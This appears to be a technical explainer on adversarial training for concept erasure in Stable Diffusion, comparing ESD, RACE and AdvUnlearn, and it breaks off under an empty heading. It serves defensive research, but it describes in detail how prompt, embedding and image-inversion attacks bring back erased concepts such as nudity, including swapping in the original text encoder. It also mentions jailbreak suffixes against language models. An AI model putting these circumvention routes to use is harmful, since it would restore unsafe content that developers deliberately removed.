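# The inner attack in adversarially trained concept erasure for image generators

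## Concept erasure, adversarial training and the inner attack

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object, a celebrity's face or nudity. The generators are text-to-image diffusion models, and most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Its developers trained it on images from the web, so it can reproduce much that they don't want it to.

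Filtering a model's output and retraining it on censored data are alternatives to concept erasure. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored unsafe images after generation, but users could disable it. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on data without explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

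Editing the weights of a finished model takes far less compute than retraining, and nobody can undo the edit by deleting a line of code. But an edit that works for the prompt "Van Gogh" may fail for an odd string of tokens that leads the model to the same kind of picture. Some methods therefore train against an inner attack, which searches for an input that makes the partly erased model produce the concept again. The next weight update, called the outer step, erases the concept at that input.

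### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table maps each token to a vector, the token embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The encoder turns the token embeddings into the text embedding $c$, which also has one vector per position, but each vector depends on the preceding tokens as well.

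The denoiser $\Phi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, reads $c$ and produces the picture. It does not work on pixels. *Latent diffusion*, the design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced, first compresses images with an autoencoder into smaller arrays called latents and runs the whole process there. To train the denoiser, the developers take a captioned image, encode it as a latent $z$, and mix in random noise $n$:

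$$z_t = a_t z + s_t n$$

The timestep $t$ sets the proportions. At a low $t$ the latent is almost clean, and at $t = 1000$ almost nothing but noise remains. The denoiser sees the noisy latent, the timestep and the text embedding, and it has to output the noise:

$$L_{SD} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,t,n}\left[\, \| n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step (for example, over 50 steps), then passing the final latent to the decoder. The text enters at every step through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which combine the text embedding with the current state of the image.

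One more device matters for erasure. At each step the sampler calls the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $w > 1$:

$$\tilde\Phi = \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,[\,\Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\,]$$

Researchers call this classifier-free guidance. The difference in the brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the image.

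### The loss of Erased Stable Diffusion

Most adversarial erasure methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, which reverses that pull and writes the reversal into the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the frozen original and $\theta$ a copy in training. The aim is a model that makes an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original associates it with the concept $c$:

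$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms, rewriting $P(c \mid x)$ with Bayes' rule and differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\,\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\,]$$

In a diffusion model each of these gradients corresponds to a noise prediction, and substituting the predictions yields the loss:

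$$L_{ESD} = \big\| \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \big( \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\,\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \varnothing)\,] \big) \big\|_2^2$$

The first term is the prediction of the copy being trained when the prompt names the concept, and the gradient flows only through this term. Everything after the first minus sign is a fixed target computed with the frozen original. The target is the original's prediction for an empty prompt minus the shift toward the concept that guidance would add, scaled by $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$ the target equals $2\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)$, the mirror image of the concept prediction about the empty-prompt prediction.

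The loss does not include the true noise $n$, and the method needs no images. The training code makes each $z_t$ by starting from noise and partly denoising it with the model being trained, using the concept as the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues use 1,000 updates at a batch size of one. To erase a named artist's style, they update only the cross-attention weights. For a concept like nudity, which must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it, they update only the denoiser's other weights.

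### Why altered prompts bring the concept back

The ESD loss constrains the model at one text embedding, that of the concept's name. The edit affects other embeddings only as a side effect, and much of the model's ability to draw the concept remains in its weights. Gandikota and colleagues had claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, but Kim, Min and Yang (2024) found otherwise in *R.A.C.E*, which proposes the adversarial method RACE. When they tested an ESD model with nudity erased, 14% of plain prompts still produced nudity, and 80% did after an attack that uses the weights. Readable prompts can also circumvent the erasure. *TEA* (2026) lists indirect and paraphrased prompts alongside adversarial ones, and *AEGIS* (2026) attributes much of the weakness to the choice of target in the erasure loss.

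Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, go further and argue that redirecting text is different from removing visual knowledge. They test erased models with TINA+, an attack that uses no text and recovers the concept by inverting images. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 60% of cases. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both train against an attack, held every prompt-based attack in the same test to a success rate of 2% or less, but TINA+ succeeded in 68% of cases against AdvUnlearn and 46% against STEREO. The same group designed both the attack and the defence that withstands it, so independent replication would be useful. Still, the result is plausible, because there is no particular reason to expect that training a model against altered text would protect it from an attack that bypasses text.

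Five attacks recur in the tests of these methods. They run against the finished model, after training has ended, and differ in what they search over:

- UnlearnDiffAtk searches over a limited number of real tokens in the prompt, with the erased model itself as the only guide.
- P4D (Prompting4Debugging) also searches over real tokens, with an unerased copy of the denoiser as a guide.
- Ring-A-Bell searches over prompts of real tokens without any gradients from the denoiser.
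- PEZ searches over whole prompts of real tokens for one that CLIP matches to a target image.
- CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) searches over the continuous values of a new token embedding, which it learns from images of the concept by textual inversion.

### Measuring robustness and damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked prompts whose image still shows the concept, in the judgement of a classifier $f$:

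$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(\text{image}_i) = \text{erased concept} \,\right]$$

A lower rate means a more robust erasure, but the rate depends heavily on $f$. After UnlearnDiffAtk, the nudity-erased ESD model scores 80% in tests by Kim and colleagues and 73.24% in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AdvUnlearn. Xiang and colleagues report 5.6%. They replaced the common detector NudeNet with a vision-language model because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. With this model as $f$, even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches only 39.8%. Different prompt sets may also account for part of the gap. For Van Gogh's style, Kim and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both use a vision transformer fine-tuned on WikiArt paintings,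 and their scores for ESD are closer, at 36% and 32%.

An ASR of zero can also occur because the model no longer generates coherent images. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed the part of their method that protects other concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk then failed every time, but normal image generation failed too. Papers therefore report two measures of damage on ordinary prompts.

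The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. An image-recognition network turns both sets into feature vectors, and the distance between their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, as the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of the text, and there higher is better.

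FID values computed from different numbers of images are not comparable, because FID runs high when the sample is small. The values below are for one unedited model and one well-known edit of it.

| Source | Images | FID, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID, ESD (Van Gogh) | CLIP score, ESD (Van Gogh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 5,000 | – | 19.16 | 0.7997 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 16.70 | 18.71 | 0.304 |
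| Yin and colleagues | 30,000 | 14.05 | 14.55 | 30.68 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 30,000 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 25.9 |

Comparing figures from different rows produces false rankings. Zhang and colleagues report an FID of 16.96 for AdvUnlearn after erasing Van Gogh, and Yin and colleagues report 15.15 for RACE, which makes RACE look better. But when Yin and colleagues ran AdvUnlearn on their own 30,000 images, it got 14.06. CLIP scores are also hard to compare across papers. Some papers multiply them by 100, different versions of CLIP give different values, and the figures near 0.8 from Kim and colleagues probably include the factor of 2.5 in the score's original definition.

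### The saddle-point problem and its form for erasure

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defence as a saddle-point problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \,\right]$$

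For each image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximisation searches the set $S$ of allowed perturbations for the $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss $L$ most. $S$ might contain, for instance, all perturbations that change no pixel by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. If the loss stays small at the true maximum, no perturbation in $S$ fools the classifier, though perturbations outside $S$ may still fool it.

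Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and returns to the allowed set after each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)) \right)$$

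Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They conceded that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist that gradient methods rarely find.

Carried over to erasure, the clean input becomes the concept's own text, $\delta$ becomes a change to that text or its embedding, and the outer step lowers the ESD loss at the altered input. A literal translation would have the attacker maximise the ESD loss. That makes for a poor attacker, since a prediction can lie far from the ESD target in any direction, including directions that decode to a smear with no trace of the concept. So Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a loss of its own, $\ell_{atk}$, which is small when the erased model,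 reading the altered text $c'$, predicts what the original model predicts for the concept:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c' \text{ within budget of } c} \ell_{atk}(\theta, c')$$

$$\ell_{atk}(\theta, c') = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \| \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, c') - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

The attacker and the defender now each minimise a different loss. This is a bi-level problem, and the min-max problem is the special case in which the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's. Kim and colleagues use the same structure, and their attacker minimises the ordinary noise-prediction loss on a picture of the concept.

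The change removes a theoretical guarantee. In the min-max problem, the outer loss at the worst perturbation is an upper bound on the loss at every other allowed perturbation. In the bi-level problem, a low erasure loss at $c^*$ doesn't strictly bound the loss over the rest of the allowed set, so robustness has to be shown by testing. The training data also varies far less. A classifier's training loss averages over many labelled images, whereas ESD trains on one concept and varies only the noise and the timestep.

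The outer loss $\ell_u$ usually contains more than the ESD term. When Zhang and colleagues combined ESD with an inner attack and nothing else, the ASR for nudity fell from 73.24% to 43.48% but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. They added a penalty for departing from the original model on a retain set of 243 harmless prompts $\tilde c$:

$$\ell_u(\theta, c^*) = L_{ESD}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\, \| \Phi_\theta(z_t, t, \tilde c) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \tilde c) \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

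That brought FID back to 19.88 but raised the ASR again to 64.79%. Moving the outer step from the denoiser to the text encoder helped more, giving an ASR of 21.13% at an FID of 19.34. This complicates comparing inner attacks, since methods often also differ in which weights they edit.

### One pass of the loop

The following pseudocode is close to RACE's algorithm, with the retain term added. For concreteness it perturbs the text embedding and uses PGD.

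```
start:  θ ← θ*            # trainable copy of the original model
repeat M times:
    draw noise n and a timestep t
    z_t ← denoise n down to timestep t, with the concept c as prompt

    # inner attack: weights fixed, perturbation moves
    δ ← random point within the budget ε
    repeat N times:
        δ ← δ − α · sign( gradient of L_atk(θ, z_t, t, c + δ) in δ )
        δ ← nearest point within the budget ε

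    # outer step: perturbation fixed, weights move
    loss ← L_ESD with c + δ in the trainable branch
           + γ · retain loss
    θ ← θ − learning rate · gradient of loss in θ
```

In RACE, only the trainable branch receives $c + \delta$, while the frozen model computes the target from the unperturbed $c$. The outer step therefore moves the outputs for the whole neighbourhood of the concept towards the same target as the output for the concept itself.

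The outer step treats $\delta$ as a constant, even though the $\delta$ that the attack finds depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for the min-max problem under smoothness conditions, provided that the attack reaches the true maximum. The theorem does not apply when the attacker has a separate loss.

The inner loop also takes up most of the training time. With 30 attack steps, one pass of AdvUnlearn takes 78.57 seconds on a single workstation GPU, or about 22 hours for its 1,000 passes. This explains why several methods reduce the computation in the inner loop, and why Zhang and colleagues also tried a single attack step.

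Designers of such a loop make five choices about the attack. They choose its entry point, which can be real tokens, token embeddings (AdvUnlearn optimises one placed before the prompt) or the text embedding. They choose its loss, including the noisy images and timesteps used to compute it. They set a budget, such as RACE's cap of 0.1 on the change to any coordinate of the text embedding. They also choose the number of steps in each attack and how often to repeat the attack as the weights change. The entry point constrains the other four choices, because a budget of 0.1 or a step of a given size has a different effect in each space.

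## Where the perturbation enters: tokens, token embeddings or text embeddings

On its way to the denoiser, a prompt is first a sequence of tokens $s$, then the token embeddings $E(s)$ from the lookup table, and finally the text embedding $c = T(E(s))$ from the text encoder $T$. The inner attack can alter the prompt in any of these forms:

$$\text{tokens:}\quad \min_{s' \in V^n} \; \ell_{atk}\big(\theta,\, T(E(s'))\big)$$

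$$\text{token embeddings:}\quad \min_{\delta} \; \ell_{atk}\big(\theta,\, T([\delta; E(s)])\big)$$

$$\text{text embeddings:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell_{atk}\big(\theta,\, T(E(s)) + \delta\big)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $[\delta; E(s)]$ means that the attack adds extra vectors before the prompt's own vectors. AdvUnlearn perturbs token embeddings, and RACE perturbs text embeddings. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the vocabulary has 49,408 entries, each token embedding has 768 numbers, and the text embedding has 77 positions of 768 numbers each.

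### Real tokens

Gradient descent can't act on tokens directly, because a prompt cannot contain slightly more of one word and slightly less of another. Attacks get around this by borrowing the gradient of the token embeddings. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the attack loss at the embedding $e_i$ in position $i$, then putting vocabulary entry $v$ there changes the loss by roughly

$$(E_v - e_i) \cdot g_i$$

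This estimate only holds for small changes, and two real tokens are usually far apart, so the attack has to run a batch of promising candidates through the model to see which ones actually lower the loss. PEZ instead keeps a continuous vector, rounds it to the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the continuous vector. P4D adopts this technique.

An attack that can choose five tokens freely has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations to search. When Zhang and colleagues test erased models with UnlearnDiffAtk, they let it add five tokens for nudity and three for styles and objects. They run it for 40 iterations with 50 sampled timesteps, which comes to 2,000 gradient computations per prompt if every iteration covers every timestep. This is practical for testing, but an inner attack has to restart after each weight update, and RACE makes 3,000 updates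 to erase a style or explicit content.

Kim and colleagues conclude that conventional adversarial training is impractical because finding adversarial prompts takes too much computation, but they don't measure how much a training run would need. Their argument is also weakened by the fact that an inner attack can stop long before it converges, as AdvUnlearn's does. A short discrete search might still produce useful training inputs, though neither RACE nor AdvUnlearn tries one.

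One variant of RACE brings in real words without a search. Kim and colleagues looked up the terms closest to "nudity" in CLIP's embedding space, which were "nude", "nsfw" and "bare", and erased those as well. The share of plain prompts that still produced nudity fell from 5% to 2%, and P4D's success rate fell from 49% to 42%, but UnlearnDiffAtk's barely changed, from 47% to 46%. FID rose from 25.16 to 30.97. Erasing synonyms apparently helps when people use synonyms in their prompts, but does little against a search that can pick strings no person would write.

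Real tokens still matter most in practice, because anyone who can type a prompt can supply them. Kim and colleagues note that services such as Midjourney rely mainly on prompts typed by users. An attacker without access to the weights can also search for a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one. *Soft Prompt Threats*, which studies attacks on language models, notes that discrete manipulations of the input transfer directly to closed models.

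### Embeddings before and after the encoder

With token embeddings, the search becomes ordinary gradient descent. The attack backpropagates its loss through the denoiser and the text encoder, then adjusts all 768 numbers in a vector slightly at each step, without having to test candidate tokens. But the resulting vector usually doesn't match any token, so nobody can type it.

Some users can still supply such a vector. Textual inversion produces these vectors, and people share them as small files that others load into Stable Diffusion. A hosting service that accepts these files exposes its model to the CCE attack even if it never releases the weights, but a service that accepts only text prompts does not.

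An attack on the text embedding doesn't have to differentiate through the text encoder. This saves some computation, but probably not much, because every attack step still has to pass through the denoiser, which is the larger network. RACE attacks the text embedding, with a cap of 0.1 per coordinate.

To feed a text embedding to the denoiser, a user has to control the code that connects it to the text encoder. A user with that control normally has the weights too, and could fine-tune the concept back in. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, they could simply download the unedited model for free. A perturbed text embedding is therefore only worth considering as a real attack when a developer releases the erased model and keeps the original private. RACE mainly uses perturbed embeddings as a substitute for adversarial prompts that takes less compute.

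| | Real tokens | Token embeddings | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack changes | The choice among 49,408 tokens at each free position | 768 numbers at each free position | Up to 59,136 numbers |
| Gradients | Through denoiser and encoder, plus trial runs of candidates; some attacks do without the denoiser's | Through denoiser and encoder | Through the denoiser only |
| Who could supply the input | Anyone who can type a prompt | Users who can load a learned embedding | Users who control the code around the denoiser |
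| Erasure method | Neither RACE nor AdvUnlearn | AdvUnlearn | RACE |

### The containment argument

The case for training on continuous inputs is that they include the discrete ones. Every prompt has a text embedding, and so does every sequence of invented token embeddings:

$$\{\,T(E(s)) : s \text{ a prompt}\,\} \;\subset\; \{\,T(e) : e \in \mathbb{R}^{77 \times 768}\,\} \;\subset\; \mathbb{R}^{77 \times 768}$$

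Any choice of $k$ real tokens is also one possible setting of $k$ free vectors. If both searches were perfect, the continuous attack would always reach a loss at least as low as the discrete attack:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times 768}} \ell_{atk}(\theta, T([\delta; E(s)])) \;\le\; \min_{s' \in V^k} \ell_{atk}(\theta, T([E(s'); E(s)]))$$

A model that withstands the attack on the left would then withstand the one on the right. The inequality is correct, but its implications for RACE and AdvUnlearn are limited because it requires the same free positions on both sides and a search that finds the minimum.

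AdvUnlearn trains with one free vector in front of the concept's name. In the nudity test, UnlearnDiffAtk puts five real tokens in front of a whole sentence, such as "woman standing in the doorway". The training region does not contain these test inputs, because one free vector cannot in general imitate five tokens and the sentence also differs from the training prompt. AdvUnlearn still cuts the attack's success rate by more than two thirds compared with plain ESD, so the edited model must be generalising from its training inputs to others outside the region.

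RACE limits its perturbation to a small box around the text embedding of one word. Adding tokens before that word moves it to a later position and changes the vectors that follow, so it is doubtful that the embeddings of attack prompts lie inside the box. Kim and colleagues do not measure how many do.

Their results for other concepts suggest that the starting point matters a good deal. RACE lowers the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk by 33 percentage points for "nudity", by 11 for "violence" and by only 5 for "illegal act". To find out why, Kim and colleagues used the original model to generate images from the benchmark's prompts and measured how well CLIP matched them to each keyword. The scores were 0.658 for "nudity", 0.533 for "violence" and 0.526 for "illegal act". They argue that the last two keywords represent the dangerous images badly, so erasing around them misses much of what the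 prompts produce. Three concepts are too few to establish this, and violence may also be harder to erase for other reasons, but the results are what we would expect if the attack searches around the wrong point.

Even inside the right region, a search may miss the inputs that matter. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that token embeddings learned from images steer the final layers of the text encoder away from the prompt they started from and towards the new subject. A vector's distance from a familiar word is therefore a poor predictor of how the encoder will interpret it. The learned perturbations were also specific to the model and to the prompt they were anchored to. This is a reason for caution in erasure, because the inner attack anchors its search to one short prompt and real attackers use many.

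Most points in embedding space match no prompt, and the encoder may be unable to produce a perturbed text embedding from any input. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so the vector at the first position, which belongs to the start marker, is the same for every prompt. An attack that changes this vector creates an input that neither typed words nor learned token embeddings could produce. The outer step then trains partly on such inputs, which may damage ordinary images.

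How much it wastes is unknown. Measuring this would take two training runs that differ only in whether the inner attack uses real tokens or free vectors, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a pair. Training against attacks in the larger space also does not guarantee safety there. CCE, which learns a token embedding, still succeeds against AdvUnlearn in 39.44% of nudity tests.

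### The attack inside AdvUnlearn

AdvUnlearn's inner attack places one randomly initialized vector in front of the token embeddings of the concept's name, for instance "nudity". It then updates this vector for 30 steps, using the gradient of $\ell_{atk}$ and a step size of 0.001. The outer step updates the text encoder on the prompt with this prefix, using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Training repeats this for 1,000 passes, each starting from a new random vector.

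AdvUnlearn's algorithm optimises a continuous vector and never rounds it to a token or projects it back into a budget. The formula that Zhang and colleagues give for this problem looks rather different, because it contains the constraint $\|c' - c\|_0 \le \epsilon$, where the norm counts how many tokens differ from the original prompt. This could easily mislead readers into thinking that AdvUnlearn trains against real prompts with a few words changed.

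The two descriptions can be reconciled. One inserted vector counts as one altered token however far it moves, so the attack always meets the constraint and needs no projection. The constraint therefore doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Any limit comes from the length of the search. If the 30-step attack uses the sign of the gradient, as the one-step version does, no coordinate can end up more than 0.03 from its random starting value. If it uses the gradient itself, that bound doesn't apply.

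Two software packages that reimplement the attack have no setting for a radius either. The documentation of Eval-Learn's *AdvUnlearn* lists a prefix on the token embeddings, 30 steps and a step size of 0.001 as defaults. The default attack method is projected gradient descent, but the listed settings include no budget to project onto. RamailoTech's *UnlearnDiffAttack* has the same defaults and also has an option to perturb the text embedding.

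Both packages start the search differently from the published algorithm. Their default is "latest", which presumably means that each attack continues from the vector the previous one found. That would change the threat model, because a vector with a fresh random start can move at most 30 steps, while 1,000 attacks with carried-over starts could add up to 30,000 steps in one direction. Comparisons between these packages' results and the published figures need to account for this setting. They also need to account for the number of updates, because Eval-Learn performs only 5 by default and warns that published results typically use 100 to 1,000.

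Receler (Huang et al., 2023) also trains against learned prompts, but it puts the defence into small adapter modules inside the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues call it the most relevant earlier work. Kim and colleagues object that its adversarial training is tied to those adapters, whereas their own can be added to other erasure methods.

### Prefix, replacement or addition

An attack on token embeddings can place its vector in different ways. Zhang and colleagues compared their prefix with two alternatives when erasing nudity. "Replace" substitutes the optimised embedding for the concept's name, while "Add" keeps the name and adds the perturbation to its embedding. The prefix gave the most robust erasure, with an attack success rate of 21.13%, compared with 36.63% for replacement and 45.07% for addition.

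This does not prove that a prefix is the stronger inner attack. UnlearnDiffAtk, which produced all three figures, also puts tokens in front of the prompt, so the prefix model was trained against the kind of change used in the test. The prefix model also has the lowest CLIP score of the three, meaning its images match ordinary prompts slightly less well, so some of its robustness may come from greater damage to the model.

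We can check this with another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They varied the weight of the retain loss, which protects ordinary images, from 0.1 to 0.7 and kept the default prefix attack. The table shows both experiments.

| Placement | Retain weight | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.3 | 45.07% | 19.60 | 0.299 |
| Replace | 0.3 | 36.63% | 19.39 | 0.298 |
| Prefix | 0.3 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
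| Prefix | 0.6 | 35.21% | – | 0.298 |
| Prefix | 0.7 | 36.63% | – | 0.300 |

At a CLIP score of 0.298, 35.21% of attacks succeed against the prefix model and 36.63% against the replacement model, which is practically the same. The prefix model keeps an advantage of about 8 points over addition. Most of its lead over replacement may therefore reflect a different position on the trade-off between robustness and quality. However, the prefix model has the best FID of the three at the default weight, which counts against this explanation. CLIP scores this close together are also a crude way to match models.

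The percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 prompts, the number of nudity prompts that Kim and colleagues use. If that is the size, each percentage has a sampling error of about 4 points, and differences between training runs would add further uncertainty.

Choices unrelated to the attack can change the result just as much. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove nudity-related prompts from the retain set. Without this filter, the attack success rate against the prefix model rises from 21.13% to 38.03%, which is higher than the rate against the replacement model with the filter.

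### Which weights can learn the defence

The entry point also limits which parts of the model the outer step can train to counter the perturbation. A perturbed token embedding passes through the text encoder, so the encoder can learn to neutralise it, and AdvUnlearn trains only the encoder. RACE adds its perturbation to the encoder's output. Retraining the encoder could shift the point around which the attack searches, but the encoder could not learn to neutralise a perturbation it never processes, so RACE edits the denoiser.

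When Zhang and colleagues applied plain ESD to the encoder, without an inner attack or a retain set, the attack success rate for nudity fell to 3.52%, but FID rose to 59.10, a sign of worse image quality. With both in place, they varied how many encoder layers the outer step could change. For nudity, robustness kept improving as they included more layers, and the initial layers alone gave too little protection. For objects and styles, the first layer was enough.

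A defence that sits entirely in the encoder can be moved to other models. Zhang and colleagues took the encoder they had trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and plugged it into three related models without further training. The success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. Protogen and DreamShaper are user-customised models, and the protection weakens as the model becomes less like the one used in training.

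The same portability also helps an attacker. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, and the original encoder is public. Someone who can feed text embeddings to the denoiser can compute them with the original encoder, which should bring the concept back without any search. None of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran supplies a text embedding directly, so their figures don't cover this case. The 68% success rate of TINA+, which bypasses the text, is consistent with this weakness. The gap is harmless in a hosted service that accepts only typed prompts, but anyone who can download a model's weights could exploit it by replacing one file.

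### Which branch reads the perturbed input

RACE gives the perturbed embedding only to the model being trained, while the frozen original model computes the target from the clean embedding. When Kim and colleagues tested this on nudity erasure, it gave an FID of 25.16 and left 5% of plain prompts producing nudity, compared with 33.12 and 8% when both models received the perturbed embedding.

A plausible reason is that the attack finds its embedding by fooling the erased model, so the original model's prediction for that unusual embedding may be a poor one to steer away from. Giving the frozen original model the concept's clean embedding keeps the target meaningful.

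Zhang and colleagues write the loss with the adversarial prompt in the whole ESD term, including the frozen branch. This probably does less harm when the perturbation is a prefix, because the original model still receives the concept's name after it. It would be a problem for the "replace" placement, where the name is gone, and this may be part of why replacement did worse.

### Discrete and continuous training in language models

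Researchers who defend language models also have to choose where the perturbation enters. Attackers typically append a string of odd tokens to a harmful request, and searching for that string takes a lot of computation for the same reasons as in image generators. Someone with the weights can optimise the input embeddings instead. *Soft Prompt Threats* presents this as a threat specific to open models that earlier research on typed inputs had neglected.

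R2D2, the defence released with the HarmBench benchmark, trains on strings of real tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) train on perturbed embeddings instead, which takes far less compute, and report that their models also become more robust to attacks that use real tokens. MixAT (2025) trains on both. The finding of Xhonneux and colleagues is the most useful for erasure because it shows that training on inputs nobody can type can protect a model against typed prompts.

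The result may not carry over directly to image generators. A language model reads token embeddings without a separate encoder, so its embedding attacks resemble AdvUnlearn's more than RACE's. Its training also covers many different harmful requests, which helps the defence generalise, while RACE and AdvUnlearn start every attack from the name of a single concept. A language model can also safely refuse a request, but an erased image generator has no equivalent response and must still draw everything else in the prompt.

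## What the attack optimises: the loss, the noisy images and the timesteps

Inner attacks commonly use one of two losses. P4D and AdvUnlearn search for an input that makes the erased model predict the noise that the original model predicts for the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk and RACE search for an input that makes the erased model good at denoising a picture of the concept. Both losses are averages over noisy images and timesteps. No method can compute these averages exactly, so each estimates them from samples, and the number of samples affects what the attack finds.

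### Matching the original model's prediction

A sampler builds an image entirely from the denoiser's noise predictions. If the erased model, given an altered prompt $c'$, predicts the same noise as the original model does for the concept $c$ at every latent along the way, both models will turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. Any remaining difference comes from the empty-prompt prediction, which guidance also uses and which the erasure may have changed. The attack therefore minimises the average squared gap between the erased model's prediction for $c'$ and the original model's prediction for $c$. This is AdvUnlearn's attack loss $\ell_{atk}$, which we call $\ell_{match}$ to distinguish it from the second loss. It requires a frozen copy of the original denoiser. Zhang and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk as a way to do without that copy, which matters to an outside attacker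 who has only the erased model. It matters much less to an inner attack, because the developer who runs the training has the original weights and the ESD loss already uses them.

### Denoising a picture of the concept

The second loss needs a picture $x$ that shows the concept. With $z$ as the latent of that picture, the attack minimises

$$\ell_{den}(\theta, c') = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,n}\left[\, \| n - \Phi_\theta(a_t z + s_t n,\, t,\, c') \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

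The attack minimises Stable Diffusion's training loss, but it changes the text input and keeps the weights fixed. Textual inversion minimises the same loss, so Kim and colleagues treat it as a targeted adversarial attack.

The justification for this loss comes from Diffusion Classifier, a method that uses an image generator to label images. Given a picture $x$ and candidate labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

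$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid c_j)}$$

A diffusion model doesn't provide $p(x \mid c)$ directly. Its training does maximise a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid c)$, and this bound is, apart from a constant and some weights on the timesteps, the negative of the denoising error. If we drop the weights and treat the bound as exact, the probability becomes

$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp\{-\ell_{den}(\theta, c_i)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{-\ell_{den}(\theta, c_j)\}}$$

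The most probable label is therefore the one that helps the model denoise the picture best. For an attack, we replace one label with a free input $c'$ and keep the others fixed:

$$p(c' \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\ell_{den}(\theta, c')} \sum_j e^{-\ell_{den}(\theta, c_j)}}$$

The sum doesn't depend on $c'$, so lowering the denoising error always raises the probability of $c'$, and the attack can ignore the other labels. Yin and colleagues derive the same loss from an upper bound based on Jensen's inequality, but the bound isn't necessary.

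The argument only concerns the probability of one picture, and an input can make that picture more probable by describing its background or lighting. A low loss on one picture therefore doesn't guarantee that $c'$ stands for the concept.

### How the two losses are related

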